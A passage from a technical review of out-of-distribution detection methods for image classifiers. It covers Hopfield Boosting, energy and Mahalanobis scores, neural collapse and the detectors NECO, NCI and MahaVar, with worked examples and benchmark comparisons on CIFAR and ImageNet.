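The product is largest, at 0.25, when both probabilities are one half, so the energy peaks on the boundary between the two memories and falls on both sides.

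Take β = 4, one known pattern at (1, 0) and one outlier pattern at (0, 1):

| Query | p(ID) | Product | Boundary energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the known pattern | 0.98 | 0.018 | −1.01 |
| Halfway between them | 0.50 | 0.250 | −0.35 |
| At the outlier pattern | 0.02 | 0.018 | −1.01 |

### Resampling and training

The network has two outputs after its penultimate layer. A linear layer produces the logits for classification, and a two-layer projection network produces the vectors for the memories. On CIFAR, training repeats three steps:

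1. Draw 128 known images at random and 128 outliers according to their current weights.
2. Fill the two memories with this batch, compute the boundary energy of all 256 vectors, and use the average as L_OOD in the joint loss L_CE + λ L_OOD. Update the whole network.
3. After each pass through the known data, fill each memory with 50,000 patterns and compute new weights for 500,000 outliers.

The new weights are a softmax over βE_b, so each outlier's weight is proportional to p(ID | z) · p(outlier | z). In the example above, training would use an outlier halfway between the patterns 14 times as often as one at (0, 1). Hofmann and colleagues liken this to boosting, a technique that combines many weak classifiers and concentrates on examples that are hard to classify. They treat each vector near the boundary as a weak classifier.

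The analogy to boosting is imperfect because standard boosting gives more weight to misclassified examples, while the boundary energy is symmetric. An outlier deep among the known patterns therefore gets as little weight as an obvious outlier, although the first is the more serious error.

The loss has the same symmetry, since lowering a vector's boundary energy moves the vector away from the boundary on whichever side it lies. The vector's label matters only because it determines which memory stores the vector during training. That memory then includes the vector's inner product with itself, which is 1, the largest possible value, and this favours the correct side.

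After training, the score is the difference between the two matches:

S(x) = lse(β, Xᵀz) − lse(β, Oᵀz)

This equals the log of p(ID | z) / p(outlier | z), divided by β. Leaving out the outlier memory gave reasonable but worse results. However, in the example, the difference is 0 both for the query halfway between the two patterns and for the query pointing in the opposite direction, which resembles neither pattern. With the known memory alone, they would score 0.71 and −0.71. The score therefore relies on an outlier memory broad enough to match most unfamiliar inputs.

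All vectors have length 1, so training has to separate R from P by direction. This requires an outlier set with inputs similar to R.

### Results and their causes

Hofmann and colleagues compared Hopfield Boosting with eight other outlier-exposure methods. They used a ResNet-18 and low-resolution ImageNet images as outliers for CIFAR, and a pretrained ResNet-50 and the larger ImageNet-21K for ImageNet-1K. The table shows the comparison with POEM, which they treat as the best earlier method:

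| Known data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | POEM | 2.28% | 99.21% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hopfield Boosting | 0.92% | 99.55% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | POEM | 11.76% | 97.34% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Hopfield Boosting | 7.94% | 98.11% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet-1K | POEM | 50.74% | 87.85% | 75.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | Hopfield Boosting | 36.60% | 91.00% | 76.3% |

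On CIFAR-100, DOS had a slightly lower FPR95 than POEM, 11.24%, and led the best competitor by 3.3 points. On ImageNet, the improvement comes from natural images and scenes. FPR95 on iNaturalist fell from 45.4% with POEM to 11.1% with DOS, but on textures it rose from 31.3% to 44.6%.

Hofmann and colleagues then removed parts of the method one after another on CIFAR-10:

| Version | FPR95 |
|---|---|
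| Full method | 0.92% |
| Without weighted sampling | 1.46% |
| Also without the projection head | 2.06% |
| Also without the outlier loss | 50.40% |

Training on outliers is clearly the main cause, but its effect is smaller than the last row suggests. Another experiment kept the network's ordinary training and only subtracted an outlier term from the HE score, which gave an FPR95 of 19.9%. The Hopfield energy is also not essential during training. A network trained with the original form of outlier exposure reached 2.72% with the HE score. Both results used a β chosen on the test sets. Hopfield Boosting's specific contributions thus lowered FPR95 from about 2.7% to 0.9%, a reduction of two thirds but a small part of the total improvement.

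Training a network for detection leaves less of its capacity for classification. Reducing λ from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered the classification error on CIFAR-10 from 5.98% to 5.02% and raised FPR95 only from 0.92% to 1.08%.

### Test images and the choice of outliers

Two of the six CIFAR test sets, the resized LSUN images and iSUN, are of little use for evaluating these methods. With CIFAR-10, nearly every outlier-exposure method reached an FPR95 of zero on them. Earlier work had found that resizing leaves artefacts in the LSUN images, and Hofmann and colleagues suspect the same of iSUN. Without these two sets, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rises to 1.4% for Hopfield Boosting and 3.4% for POEM, but the ranking stays the same.

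The artefacts may matter more in comparisons with methods that use no outliers. When Hofmann and colleagues trained PALM on CIFAR-10, it accepted 27.0% of the resized LSUN images and 25.7% of iSUN as in-distribution, but only 1.2% of SVHN. The outliers used for CIFAR are also shrunken photographs, so a network trained with outlier exposure may learn to recognize traces of image processing as well as unfamiliar content.

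Places365 has the opposite problem, in that many of the 100 images Hopfield Boosting scored as most familiar show horses, cars, aeroplanes and other CIFAR-10 classes. Accepting these images as in-distribution is correct by the label definition, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

Outlier exposure also works less well on inputs unlike those in the outlier set. On Four Shapes, a collection of simple geometric shapes, Hopfield Boosting had an FPR95 of 40.8% and energy-based outlier exposure 62.6%, although a person could easily tell these shapes from CIFAR-10 photographs. A broad outlier set can also overlap with the test data. OpenOOD's SSB-hard images come from ImageNet-21K, so a detector trained with ImageNet-21K outliers may already have seen the test classes.

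Suitable outliers are scarce or unavailable in some fields, and real outliers are not always better than synthetic ones. In Wang and colleagues' near-OOD tests on CIFAR-100, BootOOD had a higher AUROC than all four outlier-exposure methods tested, though the tests did not include Hopfield Boosting.

The two memories add little computing time, as the earlier timing of HE-style comparisons showed, but they take up storage space. If each pattern has 512 four-byte numbers, the 100,000 patterns need about 205 megabytes, several times as much as the weights of a ResNet-18. Smaller memories also work, but the results depend more on which patterns are drawn at random. In repeated draws with SVHN as the OOD data, AUROC varied least with 50,000 patterns in each memory, enough to hold the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

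## How the scores are related and what class geometry decides

Most of the scores in the earlier sections combine the same few terms, although they come from classifiers, Gaussian models and associative memories. They take inner products between the feature vector and class representations, and differ mainly in whether they also subtract a term for the feature vector's length.

### Logit energy as an incomplete density

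Suppose the features of each class are Gaussian with mean μₖ and a shared covariance C, and class k makes up a share πₖ of the data. Adding up the class densities and expanding the squares gives

log p(h) = log Σₖ exp(aₖ) − ½ hᵀC⁻¹h + constant

aₖ = μₖᵀC⁻¹h − ½ μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ + log πₖ

The aₖ are the linear class scores that earlier linked the Gaussian model to the softmax. If the classifier's logits equal the aₖ, the logit energy score is the log density without the quadratic term −½ hᵀC⁻¹h. Classification doesn't need that term, but it makes the density fall as h moves far from the classes.

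In the running example, the logits fit this model exactly, up to a constant, if the classes are equally common and have variance 4 in every direction. The quadratic term is then −‖h‖²/8. Adding this term changes the energy scores of P, Q and R from 4.03, 1.69 and 9.00 to 2.00, 1.44 and −1.25, so R goes from having the highest score to having the lowest.

Training does not force the logits to equal the aₖ, even if the Gaussian model is right. Adding the same vector v to every row of W adds v·h to every logit, which changes the energy but not the probabilities. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, settles the choice, because the rows have the smallest total squared length when they sum to zero. With equally common classes and global mean μ₀, the energy score is then

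log Σₖ exp(zₖ) = log p(h) + ½ (h − μ₀)ᵀC⁻¹(h − μ₀) + constant

This is the log of the ratio of the class mixture density to the density of a single Gaussian centred at μ₀ with the same covariance C. The relative Mahalanobis distance makes a similar comparison, but its global Gaussian has the wider covariance C₀, so only part of the quadratic term cancels. Because of the part that remains, the relative Mahalanobis distance still ranks R below P, while logit energy does not.

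Dropping the quadratic term can also help because it removes random variation in uninformative directions, which hid the signal in Ren and colleagues' simulation.

### Hopfield energy as a density

The modern Hopfield energy has the same structure, with stored patterns in place of class means. Place a Gaussian with variance 1/β in every direction on each of N stored patterns, and give all of them equal weight. If every pattern has length M, then ‖q − xᵢ‖² = ‖q‖² − 2xᵢ·q + M², and the log density of the mixture is

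log p(q) = log Σᵢ exp(βxᵢ·q) − (β/2)‖q‖² − (β/2)M² − log N + constant

The first four terms on the right are exactly −βE(q), so

E(q) = −(1/β) log p(q) + constant

The energy is therefore a rescaled negative log density. If the memory stores the two class means of the running example and β = ¼, the density is the same mixture as before, and β times the energy's log-sum-exp term equals the log-sum-exp of the logits. The logit energy score and the Hopfield score without its quadratic term then rank all inputs identically.

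If the patterns differ in length, the energy still describes a mixture of Gaussians, but pattern i has a weight proportional to exp(β‖xᵢ‖²/2). For class means at (4, 0) and (0, 8) with β = 1, the second has e²⁴ (about 26 billion) times the weight of the first. Hofmann and colleagues append one extra number to every pattern and a 1 to the query to relate their score to a support vector machine, which gives each stored example its own weight. The extra number can also make the weights equal if it is set to −½‖xᵢ‖², and the energy is then the same at both class means.

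### Which terms change the verdict on R

The next table lists the scores from the running example, with signs chosen so that a higher score means a more familiar input. SHE is the simplified Hopfield score.

| Score | P | Q | R | Most familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.971 | 0.5 | 0.9997 | R |
| GEN | −1.40 | −1.74 | −0.90 | R |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 1 | 9 | R |
| Logit energy | 4.03 | 1.69 | 9.00 | R |
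| SHE | 16 | 4 | 36 | R |
| Cosine with nearest class mean | 0.992 | 0.707 | 0.994 | R |
| Logit energy with quadratic term restored | 2.00 | 1.44 | −1.25 | P |
| Squared Euclidean distance | −0.25 | −10 | −26 | P |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance, variances 4 and 0.25 | −1 | −6.25 | −10.25 | P |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | −0.39 | −5.13 | −1.35 | P |
| Full Hopfield energy, β = 1 | −0.8 | −5.0 | −13.7 | P |

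Every score that ranks P first contains a negative quadratic term in h. The maximum logit and the log-sum-exp cannot reject R because they are convex functions of h, and a convex function that starts to rise along a straight line never falls again. If either score rises between the origin and a class mean, it therefore keeps rising beyond the mean, whatever the weights. The cosine avoids this growth only because it ignores the length of h.

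### The four properties of neural collapse

These identities assume that the logits and class means fit together in a particular way. Neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020, is a geometric pattern that makes them fit. It develops when training continues after the network already classifies all its training images correctly. It has four properties:

1. The variation within each class shrinks towards zero, so every training feature vector approaches its class mean.
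2. The centred class means μₖ − μ₀ approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two of K classes. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, and no other arrangement separates K equal angles more widely.
3. Each weight vector wₖ points in the same direction as its centred class mean.
4. The classifier picks the class whose mean is nearest to h.

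With two classes, the centred means point in opposite directions, and with three they are 120° apart. With 1,000 classes, the angles are barely more than 90°. In the running example, the global mean is (2, 2) and the centred class means are (2, −2) and (−2, 2), which satisfies the second property. The third property holds once the weight vectors are shifted to sum to zero. Subtracting (0.5, 0.5) from both vectors gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) and doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

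### How far real networks collapse

Networks in practical use only partly match this description. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, and neither collapsed completely. Earlier measurements that they reproduce show that classes cluster less tightly on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, relative to the distances between classes.

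However, the tendency appears early in training. Liu and Qin tracked the cosine between each centred feature vector and the weight vector of its predicted class in a CIFAR-10 network. Throughout training, the cosine was higher on average for known images than for house numbers. By the fiftieth epoch, a detector based on this alignment reached an AUROC of 94.4% on the house numbers, compared with 91.3% for the largest softmax probability.

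Collapse on training images also does not always extend to new ones. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, cite earlier research showing that collapse often occurred on the training set but not on the test set. This affects detection because the class means and covariances come from training features, while the threshold has to accept new images of known classes. If those images scatter more widely, a model fitted to the training features makes them look less familiar than they are. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite work showing that the weight vectors of rare classes can merge when class sizes are very unequal, which breaks the even spacing that the second property requires.

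### When a class mean repeats the logits

Under the third property, the centred mean of the predicted class c is a multiple of its weight vector:

μ_c − μ₀ = λw_c, with λ = ‖μ_c − μ₀‖ / ‖w_c‖

Since w_c·h = z_c − b_c, taking the inner product with h gives

μ_c·h = λ(z_c − b_c) + μ₀·h

The left side is the SHE score, and z_c is the largest logit. So SHE is a scaled maximum logit, up to the bias, plus the inner product of h with the global mean. With equal-length means and weights, λ is the same for every class.

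With the zero-sum weights, λ is 4 in the running example. P's top logit is 1.75 and its inner product with the global mean is 9, so its SHE score is 4 × 1.75 + 9 = 16. Both parts are larger for R, at 16 and 20, so its score is 36.

If the global mean μ₀ is zero and the biases are equal, SHE ranks inputs exactly as the maximum logit does, and storing the class means adds nothing. The rankings are also nearly the same if the biases are equal and μ₀·h hardly varies between inputs. Otherwise, SHE can contain information that the logits lack, but only from the part of μ₀ outside the span of the weight vectors, because the rest of μ₀·h is a linear combination of the logits without their biases.

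The length of μ₀ differs greatly between networks. Kim and Yoon measured 21.5 for a ResNet-50, but only 2.0 for the transformer Swin-B and 1.7 for ViT-B. The average of μ₀·h over the training data is ‖μ₀‖², or about 462, 4 and 3 respectively. The networks' feature scales differ too, so these numbers don't directly show how strongly μ₀·h affects the ranking.

Kim and Yoon trace the large mean of the ResNet-50 to its final ReLU units, which never output negative features. If all the entries of μ₀ were equal, μ₀·h would be proportional to the sum of the features. SHE would then be a top logit plus a measure of how strongly the input activates the network overall.

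The Euclidean distance to a class mean can always contain something new. Under the same alignment,

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ₀‖² − 2λz_c + a constant for each class

The first term measures distance from the global mean in every direction, including directions that W maps to zero. Storing individual training features can add more information, but complete collapse would remove this advantage. All the stored features of a class would then coincide with its mean, and HE would give the same ranking as SHE.

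### NECO: the share in the main subspace

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, use the directions outside the class geometry in a simpler way than ViM. A principal component analysis of the training features identifies the directions with the most variation. If h_main is the part of h that lies in the subspace of the first d components, the score is

S(x) = ‖h_main‖ / ‖h‖

The NECO score ranges from 0 to 1, and its square is 1 minus the residual's share of the feature vector's squared length. In the earlier example with a third feature that had no effect on the logits, (4, 0.5, 0.5) and (4, 0.5, 2) had the same logit energy, but their NECO scores are 0.992 and 0.896. ViM penalizes the length of the residual, whereas NECO depends only on proportions, so doubling a feature vector doesn't change its NECO score.

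The idea rests on a proposed fifth property of neural collapse, that the average OOD feature vector becomes orthogonal to every class mean. Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average absolute cosine between the class means and the mean feature vector of OOD images, from CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They report that this cosine tended to fall during training. For a network with ReLU features, the orthogonality can only be approximate, because two vectors without negative entries are orthogonal only if no feature is active in both. Exact orthogonality would require OOD images to activate none of the features that the known classes use.

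Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that, given this property and the first two properties of collapse, some subspace gives the mean OOD vector a score of zero and every known input a nonzero score. As they point out, this result does not cover individual OOD inputs. Suppose two OOD inputs have feature vectors (4, 0, 1) and (−4, 0, 1), and the first two coordinates form the main subspace. Their mean, (0, 0, 1), scores 0, but each input scores 0.97.

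For vision transformers, the score is multiplied by the maximum logit, partly to bring in information about the classes and partly because a network with fewer features than classes has no room for the full geometry. Using this product instead of the maximum logit alone lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 33.1% to 27.5% with a ViT and from 67.2% to 59.2% with SwinV2, so the subspace does contribute to detection. Results were weaker on DeiT, a transformer that learns partly by imitating another network.

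NECO should be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs that share the main subspace, and one near-OOD result fits this. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, NECO reached an AUROC of 88.6% on SVHN, compared with 77.2% for the maximum logit. On CIFAR-10, whose images also show everyday objects and animals, NECO reached 70.3% and the maximum logit 75.4%. With a ViT, however, NECO beat the maximum logit on CIFAR-10 as well.

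### NCI: alignment with the predicted weight

Liu and Qin's detector, NCI, replaces the class mean with a vector the classifier already contains. By the first property of collapse, a training feature vector of class c approaches μ_c. By the third, μ_c − μ₀ is a multiple of w_c. Together they imply that

h − μ₀ → λw_c

so a familiar input should point, as seen from the global mean, in the direction of its predicted class's weight vector. The score is

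S(x) = w_c·(h − μ₀) / ‖h − μ₀‖ + α‖h‖₁

where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature values and α sets its weight. The first term is the cosine of the angle to w_c, multiplied by the length of w_c. Apart from a constant for each class, its numerator is the top logit, so it amounts to a top logit divided by the distance from the global mean. The detector stores only one extra vector, μ₀.

Measuring angles from the global mean, (2, 2), separates R from P. P is then 8° from the direction of class A and R is 37° from it, whereas both are within about 7° of it when measured from the origin. With the zero-sum weights, the first term of NCI is 0.70 for P, 0 for Q and 0.57 for R. This term would still miss an input at (6, −2), which lies exactly in the direction of class A but twice as far from the global mean as the class mean.

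The score also depends on which of several equivalent sets of weights the classifier uses. With the original weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the first term is 0.80 for P and 0.99 for R, although the softmax probabilities are the same. The detector therefore needs a network whose class weights sum to nearly zero, as they do under collapse.

Liu and Qin compared the first term of NCI with other measures of alignment, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Averaged over the five test sets, the AUROC was 84.4% for the first term, 83.3% for the plain cosine, and 75.2% for the negative Euclidean distance to λw_c. They suggest that the distance did worse because λ is hard to estimate before a network has fully collapsed.

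The second term of NCI raised the average AUROC from 84.4% to 88.6% on ImageNet, where the network's clustering was weaker, but had no effect on CIFAR-10. Using the ordinary length of h instead of ‖h‖₁ gave only 85.8% on ImageNet. Adding ‖h‖₁ to the KNN score raised its ImageNet average from 82.4% to 86.4%, probably because it restores the length that KNN discards. For features without negative values, ‖h‖₁ is their sum, so it is closely related to the μ₀·h term in SHE.

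Liu and Qin argue that known inputs have large feature vectors because their classes must spread out to form a simplex. This explanation is weak because a simplex can have any size, and the classes spread around the global mean, not the origin. The second term also makes inputs like R harder to reject. In the running example, any α above 0.024 puts R ahead of P again.

### MahaVar: variance across the classes

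MahaVar, Kim and Yoon's detector from 2026, uses the distances to all the classes. A known input should be close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, so its distances should vary strongly across classes. An unfamiliar input may be fairly far from every mean, which gives a lower variance. With dₖ for the squared Mahalanobis distance to class k, computed from features scaled to length 1 as in Mahalanobis++, the score is

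S(x) = −minₖ dₖ + α Varₖ(dₖ)

The variance term is closer to a logit-based score than it looks. For equally common classes, dₖ equals hᵀC⁻¹h − 2aₖ plus a constant, where the aₖ are the linear class scores of the Gaussian model. The quadratic term is the same for every class, so it drops out of the variance, leaving

Varₖ(dₖ) = 4 Varₖ(aₖ)

MahaVar therefore takes a distance that already includes the quadratic term and adds a measure of how widely the Gaussian model's logits are spread. If the vectors were not scaled to length 1, this measure would favour R, because longer vectors have more widely spread logits.

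### What the theorem guarantees

Kim and Yoon's theorem uses Euclidean distances and centres the features before scaling them to length 1. Call the result u. The class means then form a simplex around the origin, each with the same length ℓ ≤ 1, and every known input lies within a distance ε of its class mean. This ε has to be less than half the distance between two means. The proof compares two bounds:

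- For a known input, the variance of the squared distances is at least 4ℓ²(ℓ − ε)²/(K − 1).
- For an OOD input whose inner products with the class means never exceed t in absolute value, the variance is at most 4t².

The first exceeds the second, so every known input has a higher variance than the OOD input, if

maxₖ |u·μₖ| < ℓ(ℓ − ε) / √(K − 1)

Dividing by ℓ turns this into a condition on angles. The cosine between the OOD input and each class mean must be smaller in absolute value than (ℓ − ε)/√(K − 1). Even for perfectly compact classes, with ℓ = 1 and ε = 0, the OOD input must be more than 70.5° from every class mean if there are 10 classes, 84.2° if there are 100, and 88.2° if there are 1,000. The same minimum angle applies to the opposite of each mean. An unfamiliar animal that resembles one of the known species is unlikely to meet this condition.

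In an appendix, Kim and Yoon show that an OOD input that meets the condition is also farther from its nearest class mean than any known input is. The distance to the nearest class mean alone would rank such inputs correctly, so the theorem does not explain why the variance should improve detection.

Their corollary has no angular condition but makes a stronger assumption about known inputs, namely that they deviate from their class means only within the subspace that the means span. It follows from an exact identity:

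Varₖ(‖u − μₖ‖²) = 4ℓ²ρ / (K − 1)

Here ρ is the share of u's squared length that lies in the subspace of the class means. Under the corollary's assumption, ρ is 1 for every known input, and no OOD input can exceed that. Kim and Yoon treat this as an idealized limit, but they found a higher average ρ for known inputs than for OOD inputs in all 22 combinations of network and dataset in which the network had at least as many features as classes.

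The identity implies that MahaVar and NECO rank inputs identically if NECO's main subspace is the span of the class means and the features are centred, because the NECO score is then the square root of ρ. Neither score shows which class an input resembles, or whether it resembles any. With ten classes, an input halfway between two class means lies entirely in the subspace, so ρ is 1 and the variance is as high as for a perfect class member. Its cosine with the nearest mean is only 0.67, so a distance or NCI's alignment term would distinguish it from a perfect class member.

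The requirement that ε stay below half the distance between means is also unrealistic for new images. An input that meets this requirement is nearest to its own class mean, so if the fourth property also holds, the network classifies it correctly. But the ResNet-50 that Liu and Qin tested misclassifies about 23% of ImageNet test images.

### Too few dimensions for 1,000 classes

The centred means of K classes sum to zero, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions, and a full simplex needs all K − 1. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 999 dimensions, but ViT-B has only 768 features, so its class means cannot all be equally far apart. The theory is of little use here because the class means will normally span the whole 768-dimensional space, which makes ρ equal to 1 for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

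Kim and Yoon compared the improvement over Mahalanobis++ on three ImageNet networks:

| Network | Features | Mahalanobis++ AUROC | MahaVar AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 87.05% | 88.24% | 1.19 |
| Swin-B | 1,024 | 88.29% | 89.49% | 1.20 |
| ViT-B | 768 | 87.90% | 88.20% | 0.30 |

The smaller gain for ViT-B fits the explanation, but three networks that also differ in design and training provide only weak evidence for it. ViT-B still improved, so the variance can help without a simplex.

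### What the ablations show

These are averages over the same three networks and five OOD datasets:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance alone | 59.91% | 88.90% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.24% | 62.86% |
| Mahalanobis with variance | 86.76% | 52.33% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.75% | 47.42% |
| MahaVar | 88.64% | 44.74% |

The variance alone is a poor detector. Its AUROC against texture images was 48.3%, slightly worse than chance. It raised the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis score by 6.5 points but that of Mahalanobis++ by only 0.9 points, so scaling the features to length 1, as Mahalanobis++ does, already provides most of the same benefit.

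The useful information comes from the whole set of classes. On the ResNet-50, computing the variance over only the nearest 100 or fewer classes brought no improvement, and tuning set α to zero. Tuning also gave no weight to the gap between the nearest and second-nearest class, or to the sum of all the other distances. These results are surprising if the benefit comes from one sharp minimum, because comparing the nearest few classes should reveal it.

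The best α was between 0.05 and 0.1 on the three networks. Kim and Yoon chose it using OOD validation images, which they acknowledge are rarely available in practice. On validation images, the ResNet-50's AUROC rose from 92.3% without the variance to 92.8% at α = 0.05, then fell to 89.3% at α = 0.2. Dividing the variance by the smallest distance needs no α and did about as well on this network, with an AUROC of 88.4%.

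The theorem also assumes centred features, but the working detector does not centre them. Centring made almost no difference on the two transformers, whose global means have small norms. On the ResNet-50, the network with the most room for a simplex, it lowered MahaVar's AUROC from 88.2% to 85.3% and that of Mahalanobis++ from 87.1% to 78.7%.

CIFAR-10 should suit the theory well because it has only ten classes and they cluster strongly. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, adding the variance raised AUROC from 95.5% to 98.4% on handwritten digits and from 90.4% to 92.5% on scenes. But on house numbers it lowered AUROC from 90.2% to 85.2% and raised FPR95 from 60.2% to 83.9%. Measuring collapse on the known data could not have predicted this difference between test sets, because the difference depends on where the network places images it never learned to classify.

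## How the detectors compare on benchmarks

Most papers on OOD detection train their own networks and choose their own OOD images, so their results cannot be compared directly. A few studies run detectors from several families on the same networks and images. These studies largely agree on the detectors' average ranking, but the ranking on a single network can be the reverse of the average.

### Averages on ImageNet

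Kim and Yoon ran 17 detectors on three ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B), and Müller and Hein ran 16 on 44 networks. Both studies used the five OpenOOD test sets:

| Score | AUROC, 3 networks | FPR95, 3 networks | FPR95, 44 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 80.75% | 66.41% | 52.7% |
| Maximum logit | 78.07% | 65.36% | 49.0% |
| Logit energy | 73.61% | 70.24% | 53.0% |
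| GEN | 84.65% | 60.02% | 43.6% |
| KNN | 83.36% | 63.07% | 48.9% |
| ViM | 85.93% | 54.67% | 41.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 80.24% | 62.86% | 42.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.75% | 47.42% | 34.9% |
| MahaVar | 88.64% | 44.74% | not tested |

The error rates in the last column are lower partly because many of the 44 networks were pretrained on much larger image collections. Mahalanobis++ was the best detector on 30 of the 44, and its relative version was best on another six.

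Feature-based scores do not outperform other scores as a group. GEN uses only the softmax probabilities, yet it beats KNN in all three columns and comes within about a point of the plain Mahalanobis score over the 44 networks. Scaling the features to length 1 before fitting the Gaussians gives the clearest gain.

The covariance matrix may contribute little to that gain. When Kim and Yoon replaced the Mahalanobis distance with the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean, the average AUROC fell by only 0.36 points, to 87.39%. One reason may be that they add 0.001 to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. On a ResNet-50, this is more than twice the average variance of the scaled features, so it pulls the distance towards a Euclidean one. A smaller constant might give the covariance more influence, which could raise or lower the AUROC.

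The choice of network often matters more than the choice of score, so a user may gain more by switching to a better pretrained network than by replacing the detector. On EVA02-L, the most accurate of the 44 networks, scoring by the largest softmax probability gives an FPR95 of 27.0%. Mahalanobis++ does worse than that on 32 of the 44 networks.

### Why the ranking reverses between networks

The averages over three networks hide a sharp reversal. These are the AUROC values for each network, averaged over the five test sets:

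| Score | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit energy | 84.1% | 64.3% | 72.4% |
| SCALE | 90.4% | 63.6% | 68.6% |
| ASH-S | 89.7% | 23.2% | 22.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.5% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.1% | 88.3% | 87.9% |
| MahaVar | 88.2% | 89.5% | 88.2% |

SCALE and ASH-S, the two best detectors on the ResNet-50, both change the feature vector before computing the logit energy. They multiply it by exp(r), where

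r = (sum of all features) / (sum of the features above a threshold)

The threshold is a percentile of the input's own features. ASH-S also sets every feature below the threshold to zero.

These operations suit a network whose last step is a ReLU, because its features are never negative. The ratio r is then at least 1 and measures how much of the total activation lies outside the largest features. For the features (4, 3, 1, 0), with the largest two above the threshold, r is 8/7. Transformer features can be negative, so positive and negative values can cancel. For (4, 3, −3, −4), r is zero even though all four features are active. ASH-S also deletes the negative features, which the final layer also uses. Its AUROC of about 23% reflects a systematic error, since reversing the sign of the score would give 77%.

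The design of the network does not explain the whole reversal, however. Logit energy and the plain Mahalanobis score also change places between networks with the same design but different training. The next table gives the FPR95 of three ResNet-50s on the five test sets. The first is the one in Kim and Yoon's study and the other two come from Müller and Hein:

| ResNet-50 | Logit energy | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
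|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weights from the torchvision library | 64.3% | 83.9% | 45.1% |
| Different weights, 80.9% accuracy | 95.9% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| Contrastive training, 78.7% accuracy | 47.3% | 95.5% | 44.5% |

The Mahalanobis score's FPR95 is 46 points lower than energy's on the second network and 48 points higher on the third. ASH-S has the lowest FPR95 on the third network, 40.6%, but its FPR95 on the second is 80.3%, so non-negative features are not enough to make it work. Pretraining has a similar effect on other architectures. Energy has an FPR95 of 90.9% on a ConvNeXt-B trained only on ImageNet-1K and 40.1% on one pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

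Krumpl and colleagues used the ResNet-50 design for all 56 models to isolate the effect of training. No detector was best for every training recipe. Mean AUROC rose with classification accuracy from the adversarially trained models to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularization, such as blending pairs of training images.

Mahalanobis++ varies least across the three ResNet-50s, from 44.5% to 52.0%. This stability is a better reason to use it than its average, because a user has one network and usually no OOD images for comparing detectors.

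### CIFAR and the choice of measure

On CIFAR-10, the winner depends on the measure. With a ResNet-18 and six OOD datasets, Kim and Yoon found that KNN had the highest AUROC and logit energy the lowest FPR95:

| Score | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 89.9% | 51.3% | 78.7% | 79.9% |
| Logit energy | 90.1% | 39.8% | 80.3% | 78.3% |
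| KNN | 91.8% | 45.7% | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1% | 66.5% | 66.9% | 90.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 90.8% | 49.6% | 82.8% | 70.3% |
| MahaVar | 91.1% | 45.6% | 83.8% | 68.0% |

A system that will run at a fixed threshold, accepting about 95% of known images, should choose by FPR95.

Most work on CIFAR still uses small networks trained from scratch, which makes detection look harder than it is with current pretrained networks. For CIFAR-100, Müller and Hein report an FPR95 of 72.9% for Mahalanobis++ on a ResNet-18 and 18.6% on a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Even using the largest softmax probability as the score gave an FPR95 of 52.2% on that transformer. Part of this gain may come from overlap between the pretraining and test data, since the OOD sets include Tiny ImageNet, whose classes come from the same source as the pretraining images.

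OpenOOD v1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, compares about 40 methods, including some that change the training, and no method leads on every benchmark. CIDER, which uses prototypes to train a network to form compact, widely spaced classes, did much worse there than in its own paper. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it reached an AUROC of 73.1% on near-OOD images, which show unfamiliar objects, compared with 80.3% for the largest softmax probability on an ordinary network. CIDER beat that baseline on far-OOD images, such as digits and textures, by 80.5% to 77.8%.

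### Independent results for SHE

The designers of the simplified Hopfield energy (SHE) reported that it beat the best earlier detectors with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the known data. OpenOOD v1.5 does not confirm this. On near-OOD images, SHE had a lower AUROC than the two standard output-based scores on all four benchmarks:

| Known data | Largest softmax probability | Logit energy | SHE |
|---|---|---|---|
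| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 87.6% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 80.9% | 79.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0% | 75.9% | 73.8% |

On far-OOD images, SHE also trailed the energy and softmax scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, but for ImageNet-1K it reached 90.9%, compared with 89.5% for energy and 85.2% for softmax. The ImageNet-1K network was a ResNet-50 with non-negative features, so SHE partly measured their overall activation.

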